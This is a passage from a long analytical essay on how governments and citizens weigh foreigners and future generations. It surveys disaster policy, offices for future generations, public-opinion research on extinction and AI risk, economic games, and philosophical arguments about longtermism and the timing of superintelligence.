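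Democracies have generally fared better in disasters than other states. Matthew Kahn (2005) examined deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 and found that democracies suffered fewer. Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had ever had a major famine. In China, tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961 while local officials reported false harvest figures. Information accounts for much of the difference. Research cited by Healy and Malhotra found that Indian politicians respond more strongly to crises where the news media are more active.

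But famines and floods are visible, so this evidence is more relevant to response than to early prevention. Democracies also tend to be richer, which makes comparison difficult. China's handling of COVID-19 gives some sense of how a dictatorship uses extra time. The government controlled the virus for almost three years with measures that few elected governments could have kept up. When it lifted them in December 2022, only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster. Freedom from elections let the government impose heavy burdens, but it did not ensure that the government used the time well.

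### Offices for future generations

Several legislatures have tried to plan further ahead by appointing someone to represent future generations. Israel's Knesset created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its head, the former judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from ministries and ask for time to comment on bills, which gave him some power to delay them. Some legislators came to resent his interference. The Knesset did not appoint a successor when his term ended in 2006, and it abolished the office in 2010.

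Hungary's parliament elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as commissioner for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints and challenge projects that threatened the environment. His early cases included a straw-burning power station planned near the Tokaj vineyards. In 2012, a new constitution made the commissioner a deputy to a general ombudsman, with fewer powers of his own. A parliament can usually get rid of an office that inconveniences it, and a more effective office will inconvenience it more.

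Finland's Committee for the Future has existed since 1993, probably in part because nobody sees it as a threat. Its 17 members of parliament study new technologies and draft parliament's reply to a report on the future that the government issues once a term. The committee rarely handles bills and does not control spending, so it is hard to trace any particular budget decision to it. Finland did enter the pandemic with unusually large stocks of medical supplies, but it was fear of a rival that had led it to plan that far ahead. The stocks came from a national supply agency with roots in preparing for war, with Russia the main concern.

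Wales went further in 2015 with its Well-being of Future Generations Act, which requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a commissioner to advise and review them. In 2019 the Welsh government dropped plans for a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1.4 billion. The commissioner, Sophie Howe, had campaigned against it. The first minister gave cost and environmental damage as his reasons, and the planning inspector had recommended building the road, so the Act may have influenced the decision but didn't require it. The courts have been reluctant to enforce the Act. When campaigners tried to use it against a school closure, the High Court refused to hear the case because it found the Act's duties too general.

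The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required a risk assessment but did not change political incentives. RAND published the assessment in October 2024. It covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI, and concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

The Act provided no money for reducing those risks. In April 2025, about five months after RAND published the assessment, the federal disaster agency canceled a multibillion-dollar grant program for protecting communities against natural disasters, calling it wasteful. A federal court later blocked the cancellation. The program covered floods and fires, not human extinction, but the attempt to cancel it suggests that an official assessment of catastrophic risk did little to protect funding even for ordinary disaster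 prevention.

The United Nations adopted its Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. Governments promised to take the interests of later generations into account and noted a proposal for a special UN envoy. They also agreed to review their progress at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no budget, but a government that ignores it may be asked to explain itself at the review.

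### Whose descendants?

The national offices mostly look after their own country's future residents. Their work can also help foreigners when a danger crosses borders, as when an office gets its government to prepare for pandemics or cut carbon emissions. It helps them less when a government can protect its own people by endangering others. Israel's commission had no authority over defense or foreign affairs, where such choices usually arise.

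The Welsh Act is a partial exception. One of its seven goals is a "globally responsible Wales", which means public bodies should consider whether what they do for Wales could also benefit the rest of the world. But Wales has no army or foreign policy of its own, so its public bodies have never had to weigh this goal against national survival. The UN declaration covers future people everywhere but gives nobody the power to act for them.

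As the loss ratio showed, a government that counts only its own people loses the same future generations whether its nation is permanently destroyed or humanity dies out. An ombudsman for those generations could persuade it to spend more on vaccines and levees, but might also support a dangerous weapons program, arguing that defeat would leave the nation's grandchildren under foreign rule.

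## What experiments and surveys show about citizens' priorities

Budgets and laws show what governments do, but their citizens might want something else. If voters gave foreigners and later generations more weight than governments do, a more responsive government might be more careful with everyone's lives. Researchers have mostly studied concern for foreigners and concern for later generations separately. In the best-known studies, they did not ask people to compare the destruction of their own country with human extinction, so anyone estimating a typical citizen's loss ratio has to infer it from answers to other questions.

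### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Parfit guessed that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of humanity than between that war and extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his guess on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the deaths to 80 percent, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, and those participants then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third.

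The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions. The table shows the share who thought the second step, from near-extinction to extinction, was worse.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No prompting | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe sterilizes people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| A reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future | 50% | 39% |
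| Survivors' descendants will have a long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about how most people compare the two steps. The first step kills four times as many people as the second. Someone who counts lives should therefore call the second step worse only if they value the lost future at more than 60 percent of the present population, or about 4.9 billion lives. If they expect 100 billion people to live later, they must give each one at least about a twentieth of the weight of a living person. Most people's unprompted answers suggest that they give future people less weight than that, or that they were not thinking about future people at all.

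The reminder supports the second explanation. It contained nothing surprising, yet it roughly doubled the share of people who thought extinction was the bigger step. The sterilization and zebra versions suggest that people focus on the victims when they imagine a massacre, though the effect of sterilization in the American sample was too small to rule out chance.

The utopian version is harder to interpret. Schubert and colleagues told people that the future would have no war, crime or sadness, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. In a separate study, 183 Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present, so the two-thirds or more who gave extinction special weight in the utopian version were judging a future that few of them expect. The researchers also tested people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.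 Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking without prompting, 24 thought extinction was the bigger step, so the question does distinguish people who care strongly about the long-term future.

None of these versions mentions nationality. Someone who values every living person equally but ignores the future will say that the first step is worse, and someone who cares only about compatriots may say the same. The results are therefore evidence that respondents give little weight to the distant future, but not that they care more about compatriots than about foreigners.

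### Important, but rarely the top priority

People may consider extinction terrible and still want their government to spend its money on something else. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the priority people give to preventing extinction depends heavily on whether they have to weigh it against other issues. In a 2022 survey of 185 Americans, 63 percent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues in 2024, on average extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

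Survey respondents tended to see human extinction as a real danger but not as the top priority. The median American in the 2022 survey put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5 percent, but said it would have to be 30 percent for preventing extinction to become the top priority. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the corresponding figures were 15 and 40 percent. The differences between the two countries could be due to chance, and both samples were small and came from online panels.

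A 5 percent chance of extinction means about 17 million expected American deaths, so indifference to foreigners cannot explain why Americans ranked the problem below homelessness. They may have ranked it low because they doubt that government can do much about it. In the 2022 survey, 92 percent thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but people may value a slight reduction less than a better hospital.

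Coleman and colleagues also tried to persuade people to give preventing human extinction a higher priority. They first asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. When asked the same question about human extinction, this half gave a median of 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for the other half. But when dividing resources between extinction and ordinary problems, they gave extinction no more priority than the other half did. Teaching people to multiply probabilities by consequences did not raise its priority either.

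Coleman and colleagues' own averages give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. On a scale from −3 (strongly favor ordinary issues) to +3 (strongly favor preventing extinction), the untreated group in January 2023 averaged 0.54. Two months later, another untreated group answered much the same question and averaged −0.68. Because these averages fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, they are a weak basis for saying what the public wants.

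### Polls about AI

Recent polls on AI show the same gap between believing in a danger and making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken in late May and early June 2026. Of these voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The headline is too harsh on them, because someone who cannot pay the rent may name two more immediate problems, and may see no way for a voter to prevent extinction.

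When pollsters ask about AI by itself, most Americans favor caution:

- In May 2026, 71 percent said AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).
- In June 2026, voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 14, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).
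- In a 2025 poll, 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Respondents rated extinction among the top reasons not to build it.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent thought government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53 percent of Republicans.

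The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both favor stricter rules, so it helps that the other two polls point the same way. But respondents gave up nothing by answering as they did. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between standards and no regulation, not between standards and losing the lead to China. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how important it was for the United States to lead in AI, but their answers do not show how much danger they would accept in order to lead. Voters can want both safety and the lead as long as nobody makes them choose, and Trump and Bessent have also taken the position of wanting both.

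These polls suggest that the public is more cautious than the administration, which has resisted binding rules. They do not show that the public is more cosmopolitan, because fear that AI could kill them is reason enough for Americans to want it regulated.

### Dividing money between compatriots and foreigners

The largest study of how people value foreigners, *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), surveyed 63,788 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone, in 2020 and early 2021. Each person divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a comparable local sum, between a random stranger from their own country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world. The two recipients had the same standard of living, and the person dividing the money could not keep any of it. On average across countries, people gave 37.5 percent to the stranger from anywhere in the world.

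In the simplest version of Cappelen and colleagues' model, the ratio of the two shares equals the ratio of the weights. A person who gives the foreigner 37.5 percent and the compatriot 62.5 percent therefore has a foreign weight of 0.6. A US government with that weight would have a loss ratio of about 15. It would refuse the military leaders' gamble even if losing the war meant national destruction, since refusing in that case requires a ratio of only 9.9.

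But the weights people use when sharing money may not apply to deaths, and individuals differ widely from the average. When people divided money between a stranger and a member of one of their own groups, they split it equally in half of all decisions and gave the stranger nothing in 15 percent. Across all the questions, people in China, India and Israel gave the more distant person around 26 percent, while Ethiopians gave 46 percent. Americans gave more than people in about two-thirds of the countries.

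People who favored compatriots mostly seemed to think they were right to do so. When the interviewers asked half the sample to do what was morally right, the average split hardly changed.

The use of imaginary money doesn't seem to explain the results either. In American tests, people's hypothetical choices closely matched their choices with real money. People who were more generous toward foreigners were also slightly less supportive of a strong military. On a four-point scale, someone who split the money equally with the foreigner was about 0.1 points less supportive than someone who gave the foreigner nothing, so generosity is only a weak predictor of views on war.

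In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations*, Angelo Romano and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own country and from others. People cooperated more with compatriots, to a similar degree everywhere, whether or not others could see their choices. Distrust may explain part of the difference, because a player who expects a foreigner to cheat has reason to hold back even if he cares how much the foreigner wins.

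### Whose interests do voters defend?

*Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports a survey that asked 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain which group they defend when they vote. Of these, 22 percent chose humans, 20 percent chose all sentient beings, animals included, 33 percent chose their fellow citizens or Europeans, and 15 percent chose their family and themselves. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) reports a survey of 12,001 people in eleven rich countries, in which 45 percent chose humans or sentient beings and 32 percent chose their fellow citizens.

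These answers may make people seem more altruistic than they are. Someone who says he votes for humanity may still count a compatriot for more, and his answer doesn't show what he would sacrifice. Fabre and colleagues therefore asked about a costly policy, which would cap the world's carbon emissions, sell the rights to emit, and divide the proceeds equally among all the world's adults. After hearing that the typical person in their country would lose money, 54 percent of Americans and 76 percent of Europeans supported it.

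To find out whether people were exaggerating, the researchers used a list experiment:

1. One group sees a list of policies and says how many it supports, but not which ones.
2. A second group sees the same list with the global climate policy added.
3. The difference between the two averages gives the share who support the added policy, although no individual has to admit to opposing it.

This produced almost the same level of support as the direct question. Opinions were less stable when people thought about the policy for longer. After Americans read six arguments against the policy and three in favor, support fell by 11 points, enough to threaten a narrow majority.

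Fabre found that people widely accept sending money abroad but have little interest in the subject. When people divided the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses, they gave an average of 17.5 percent to public services in the poorest countries, slightly less than an equal share. But when Fabre let them write freely about their concerns, they mostly mentioned the cost of living and hardly ever mentioned global inequality.

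In a yearly Ipsos survey of 22,000 people in 31 countries, 57 percent want international bodies to have the power to enforce solutions to shared problems, but only about a third feel more like citizens of the world than of their own country, according to Democracy Without Borders. Support for giving international bodies this power has been falling.

### Killing foreigners to save compatriots

People who would share money fairly with a foreigner may think differently about a foreigner in an enemy country during a war. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave Americans an invented news story modeled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. In the story, Iran attacks a US warship and Congress declares war. The president can either send troops to march on Tehran, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city (summarized in Stanford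 News, 2017).

About 60 percent of respondents approved of using the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost as many approved when it would kill two million. The Harvard Crimson (2017) quotes Sagan as calling it politically very significant that support did not drop. However, the share who would themselves prefer the strike fell from about 56 percent to 48 percent.

Someone who approves of the first strike only because it reduces the weighted number of deaths must value an Iranian life at less than a fifth of an American life. For the second strike, the weight must be below 0.01, far less than the 0.6 that corresponds to the average division of money. But respondents may not have decided this way. If approval barely changes when foreign deaths rise twentyfold, many of them are probably not weighing deaths at a fixed rate.

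They may have had other reasons for approving. Iran started the war in the story, and many supporters held Iranian civilians partly responsible for it. Some may have thought the bomb would end the war quickly and save Iranian lives too. Question wording also affects support. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated a version of the experiment with conventional bombs and found that support fell when they asked people to think about law and ethics.

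Americans are not unusual in their willingness to accept such strikes. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino presented a different scenario to people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons. They found substantial support in all four countries for nuclear strikes that would work better than conventional ones.

Unlike the Iranians in the experiment, most of the people whom human extinction would kill would not be enemies of the United States. A respondent who would sacrifice two million Iranians might refuse to sacrifice Austrians or Indians, the kind of bystanders whom fallout from the 1961 American war plan would have killed. The experiment is good evidence of how Americans treat an enemy, but it probably understates how much they value most foreigners.

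### Games with a shared disaster

Laboratory games can show what people do when their own money is at stake, while surveys record what they say they would do. Games also let researchers change one condition at a time. Several simulate a group that has to pay to prevent a disaster.

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced one of the best-known experiments. They put 180 students in Germany into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group's payments reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If they fell short, everyone faced a known risk of losing that money.

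| Risk of losing everything if the group falls short | Average kept by a player who pays nothing when the group falls short | Kept by a player who pays a fair share when the group succeeds | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 90 percent, paying was clearly worthwhile for everyone, yet half the groups failed. Players didn't have to care about outsiders or the future to want their group to succeed, so the groups failed because they coordinated poorly or because each player hoped the others would pay.

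*Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether groups could prevent a disaster when they did not know how much they needed to contribute. Players in groups of ten could discuss pledges before contributing chips. When they knew that 150 chips would prevent a disaster costing each player €15, most groups succeeded, and they still did when the size of the loss was uncertain. When the number needed could be anything from 100 to 200, contributions collapsed, and nearly all groups gave so little that disaster was almost certain.

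The payoffs show why. When the threshold is known and the group has promised exactly the 150 chips needed, a player who withholds one chip saves at most €1 and loses €15. When the threshold is uncertain, one more chip within the possible range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. Each player gains 15 cents from the lower risk and another 5 cents that every chip brings to everyone. After the group has used its cheapest chips, each further one costs €1. The ten players together gain €2 from it, so the group should pay, but no individual has a selfish reason to.

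Nobody knows where the thresholds for extinction risks are. For example, no one can say exactly how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, so a government that goes slightly further than it promised can always hope it is still below the limit. In a later study, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperated again when the range of uncertainty was narrow enough.

### Paying for people who come later

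In the games described so far, the people who paid also received the benefit. In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013), Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues varied when the benefit arrived and who received it. Their players were also in groups of six, with €40 each and a group target of €120. A group that reached the target earned another €45 for each member, while a group that missed it would probably lose this money. When successful players received the money the next day, 7 of 10 groups reached the target. When they had to wait seven weeks, 4 of 11 did. In the third version, the researchers would spend the €45 on planting oak trees, which would absorb carbon over several decades and benefit later generations. None of the 11 groups reached the target.

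The third version changed more than the date of the reward. The reward also went to other people instead of the players, and it was trees instead of cash. The result therefore doesn't prove that people care little about future generations. A student who would not pay €20 to plant trees for people in 2060 might not pay it to plant trees for strangers today. The experiment shows that self-interest motivated much of the players' behavior in the first version, but it cannot separate selfishness from neglect of the future.

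Oliver Hauser and colleagues (2014) found more goodwill in *Cooperating with the future*. In each group, five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. Although about two-thirds of players took no more than their fair share of 10, most groups took more than 50.

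If each of five players independently had a two-thirds chance of taking 10 from the pool and otherwise took 20, all five would take 10 in only 13 percent of groups, and a single player taking 20 would be enough to ruin the pool. But at least three of the five would want to take 10 in 79 percent of groups. When Hauser and colleagues let players vote and gave everyone the median amount, groups consistently preserved the pool. Voting stopped the greedy minority and reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did too.

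When the vote bound only some players, the others could still take too much, and the pool usually failed. A national election has the same weakness, because a majority of Americans can restrain the United States but not China. In technological races, a vote that bound every competing country would help most, but nobody can hold one.

Like the other games, this one used small sums, and the players knew they were in an experiment. The later players did not belong to a rival group. Nobody had to choose between protecting future strangers and protecting their own families, so the results are weak evidence of how voters would behave in a war.

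### Citizens and their governments

Citizens seem less parochial than their governments about sharing in peacetime. A typical person in the Cappelen survey divides money as if a foreigner counted for 0.6 of a compatriot, while American foreign aid is sometimes said to imply a weight of about 1/2,000. But people in the survey could not keep the money they divided, whereas money spent on aid could instead fund lower taxes or spending at home. It is fairer to compare people's support for particular policies with what their governments do, and even by that measure the public is more generous than the government in much of the rich world.

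Fabre and colleagues offer several explanations for this gap. Politicians may not know what voters think, or may believe that other countries would never agree. National media and elections may encourage everyone to think in national terms, and wealthy people who would pay for redistribution may have too much influence. Fabre's later survey gives indirect evidence for the first explanation. The median citizen underestimated support for the global climate policy in their own country by 16 points, and politicians who make the same mistake would promise less than voters want.

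Low salience may matter more, because a politician loses little by ignoring a view that people hold sincerely but seldom think about. The record of disaster spending also suggests this. If voters care most about the cost of living, a government can neglect foreigners and extinction risk and still represent those voters fairly well.

These studies don't show that citizens would be less parochial than officials in a war, and some evidence suggests they would be more so. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Reid Pauly (2018) examined records of American war games from 1958 to 1972, in which officials and military officers played through invented crises. Unlike most of Sagan and Valentino's respondents, the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The players may have had stronger moral scruples or worried more about their reputations. They also often had to consider Soviet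 retaliation, whereas the Americans who approved of bombing Iran had no such retaliation to fear.

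## The moral argument for giving future people equal weight

Philosophers who consider extinction far worse than the destruction of any one country usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. A person's nationality does not change how much that person's life counts.
2. Neither does a person's date of birth.
3. The future may hold a very large number of people.
4. It is a loss if people who would have had good lives never exist.
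5. Human extinction would therefore be a far greater loss than the destruction of any nation.

Cosmopolitans by definition believe that nationality doesn't affect how much a person matters, and many believe the same about date of birth. They can hold both views without being longtermists or thinking that never existing is a loss. If Americans count all living people equally and count nobody else, extinction is about 24 times as bad as the destruction of the United States. Counting people who might never exist raises that figure to hundreds or even millions.

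Much of the argument comes from Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he held that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe, and that when someone lives does not affect the value of their happiness. He also thought a larger population was better as long as total happiness rose. He wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be, for a utilitarian, "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

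### Nationality and date of birth

Peter Singer made the best-known modern case for helping people regardless of distance in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which he wrote while millions of refugees were fleeing East Bengal. He argued that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy, and that it makes no moral difference if the person in need is on another continent. He judged governments by the same standard. Britain had given the refugees £14.75 million and expected to spend £440 million on developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Singer concluded that the British government valued the plane about thirty times as highly as the lives of nine million refugees.

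His argument concerns people who are already alive and in need, so someone can accept it without taking a view on people in the distant future. Other cosmopolitans believe that we owe foreigners equal treatment because we trade and share institutions with them. Such reasons may not extend to the distant future. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns (2025), in *Do we have relational reasons to care about intergenerational equality?*, argue that reasons for equality based on relationships do not apply between generations that never overlap. But their argument is about how to distribute goods, so someone who accepts it can still think that a death in 2300 is as bad as a death today.

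Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, argued that distance in time has no moral importance itself and only tends to accompany things that do. Later effects are often less certain, later generations may be richer, and money invested now will grow. Analysts can allow for each of these where it applies, but none justifies the same yearly discount on everything. For example, investment growth is a reason to discount the cost of repairing a dam in a century, but not deaths from leaking radiation, because no investment can bring those people back.

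In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Parfit asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a pure time preference of only 1 percent a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would have counted as much as about 700 million deaths today.

Impatience is easier to defend within a single life. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) points out that if morality is about satisfying people's preferences, a person's preference for good things sooner has to count, however irrational. This defense fails between generations because the people who would have to wait are not the ones who prefer to have things now.

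John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, rejected pure time preference, as utilitarians do. But he did not think his principles for sharing wealth within a society applied to the whole world, so it is possible to treat generations alike without treating all nations alike.

### How many people might live in the future

Greaves and MacAskill, in *The case for strong longtermism*, begin by pointing out that civilization is young. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years, and if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left. At today's birth rate, about 26 trillion more people would be born in that time. That would make extinction about 78,000 times as bad as the destruction of the United States, assuming that losing one nation did not reduce the number of people born later.

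Bostrom went further in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years, 10 million billion people could live in the future. He calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

These figures describe what is possible if humanity survives. The expected number of future people also depends on how likely humanity is to last that long, and that number might be much smaller because humanity may face constant danger.

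### Is it a loss if people are never born?

The statement "future people matter as much as we do" can mean either that people who will exist count equally or that it would be a loss if future people never existed.

Suppose a country buries nuclear waste in containers that will leak in 500 years. If the people alive at that time matter as much as people today, the country should use better containers. But this principle gives no reason to prevent extinction. If humanity dies out before the containers leak, the waste will not poison anybody. To conclude that extinction would be a loss on the scale of trillions of lives, one must also believe that it is bad if those future people never exist.

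Many people reject that belief because they hold a *person-affecting view*, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Killing people harms them, but nobody is harmed by never being born. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that we favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, a war that killed everyone would still be terrible for its victims, but Parfit's sterilizing disease would be bad mainly because of the last generation's grief and hardship.

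Person-affecting views have trouble with decisions that affect who will be born. If a government uses up its natural resources quickly, people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children. After a few centuries, nobody may be alive who would have existed under a more careful policy. If the people living then are poor because the resources are gone, they can't complain that the policy made them worse off, since without it they would never have been born. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. Most people think the government did something wrong, but a strict person-affecting view can't easily explain what.

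Miserable lives raise another difficulty for the view that future happiness does not count in favor of humanity's survival. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would only suffer, so future misery seems to count against survival. But if misery counts and happiness doesn't, painless extinction looks desirable, because some future lives are sure to be miserable. A defender of the view can avoid this conclusion by giving no weight to misery either, but then has no objection to creating the suffering child.

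John Broome showed that neutrality about new people is also hard to state consistently. His argument compares a world without Ana, a second where she has a good life, and a third where she has a better one, with everyone else equally well off in all three. If adding Ana makes the world neither better nor worse, all three worlds are equally good. But the third is better for Ana than the second and no worse for anyone else. Defenders can avoid the contradiction by replying that worlds with and without her are not comparable, but then they can say less about policies that change the size of the population.

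The opposite view, that the value of a population is the sum of the well-being in it, has an implication at least as hard to accept. On this view, a population of 2 trillion people with lives barely worth living, at one unit of well-being each, is better than a population of 10 billion people with excellent lives, at 100 units each. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*, and it is a good reason to doubt that value adds up in this way.

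The argument that extinction is far worse than the loss of a nation does not require adding up all lives at equal weight. Even if never existing were only a thousandth as great a loss as dying, the 26 trillion people who would never exist would still make extinction about 100 times as bad as the destruction of the United States. The ratio stays near the cosmopolitan's figure of 24 only if these people are given almost no weight.

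### Other reasons to want humanity to survive

Some philosophers explain why extinction would be bad without claiming it is good to create happy people. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines someone who will live a normal lifespan but knows the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. He also imagines a world in which everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody dies early in either case, yet Scheffler thinks people would lose interest in much of what they do. A researcher would see little point in working on a cancer treatment that would take longer to develop than humanity had left. So humanity's survival matters to people alive today, even if nobody is harmed by not being born.

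This loss does not grow in proportion to the number of future people, since a future of a few centuries might be enough to make the research worthwhile. It can also be a reason to care about a nation's survival. A poet who writes in Welsh may need later generations of Welsh speakers as much as the researcher needs later generations of patients, so the end of Wales might be almost as bad for the poet as the end of humanity.

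In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself and that the right response to this value is to sustain it. Someone can want humanity to continue without wanting the largest possible population, just as someone can want a language to survive without wanting as many people as possible to speak it. On Frick's view, extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. But the view does not specify how much worse, so it cannot settle exactly how much risk to humanity a government should accept to save its own people.

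### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much risk people should accept if they count only those who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The average person now alive can expect about 40 more years. If superintelligence led to cures for aging and everyone had the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when:

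(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|
| People gain 1,360 years | 97% |
| The same gain, but each year's delay makes a year of life worth 3 percent less | 44% |
| People gain only 20 years | 33% |

Impatience makes people more cautious in this example, because most of the benefit would come centuries from now.

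These limits apply only if the alternative is never to build superintelligence. If safety research steadily lowers the risk, it may be better to wait, although some people will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(yearly death rate now − yearly death rate afterwards) ÷ (yearly death rate now + rate at which the risk falls)

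The death rate is 2.5 percent before launch and 0.07 percent afterwards. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people who count only those now alive should launch once the risk falls to about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, they would wait about nine years.

The same formula works for humanity's survival if we replace the death rate with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent for that risk in his work on climate change. If a successful launch removed that risk, the best time to launch would be when the risk from AI had fallen to about 1 percent. Counting only people now alive therefore makes the acceptable risk about twenty times as high. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk could justify even very long delays for the sake of future generations. In *A simple model of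 AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder also found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity and that selfish actors should accept more.

A successful launch would benefit Americans and foreigners alike, and a failed one would kill them all, so a government that counts only living Americans should accept roughly the same risk as one that counts every living person. If that government has no rival to fear, it gambles because of its short time horizon rather than its lack of concern for foreigners. Countries might still disagree about when to launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, according to Bostrom.

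Bostrom does not claim that governments should accept a 97 percent risk, and he says that his results do not imply any particular policy. In his more detailed models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because safety research should progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom appears to have replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI development, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

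Another reply in defense of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view than Bostrom's model, since they care relatively little about living foreigners. That describes how they decide but doesn't justify it. This narrower view also doesn't make the gamble look better or worse, because the calculation comes out much the same for one country as for the world.

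### Caring more about nearer generations

Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and people seem entitled to care more about their grandchildren than about descendants a thousand years from now. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, asks whether this could justify pure time preference, which economists write as δ, and calls the idea *discounting for kinship*.

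Mogensen does not think that people who live later have a lower moral status. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that everyone else should care most about her. The usual objection to pure time preference is that a date of birth can't make someone matter less, so it does not refute discounting based on kinship.

But kinship can justify only a limited discount. As Parfit noted, family ties add to the concern people owe to everyone, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a living stranger. A discount of 1.5 percent a year for 500 years would make one person alive today count as much as 1,710 people living then. By Parfit's reasoning, only someone who would favor one relative over 1,710 living strangers could accept this. Mogensen considers that excessive and suggests the weight on future people should probably never fall below about 1/500.

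Kinship also gives a present-day Dane no reason to favor today's Nigerians over Nigerians born in 2200, because most people in both groups are about equally distant relatives. Mogensen responds by considering what the whole world community should do together. He imagines two parents who don't know each other. Each parent's child is drowning, and so is a third person whom neither knows. The parents can save exactly two people if they cooperate. Neither has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their own two children. In the same way, everyone now alive could have a shared reason to favor the next generation, who will be their children, over later generations.

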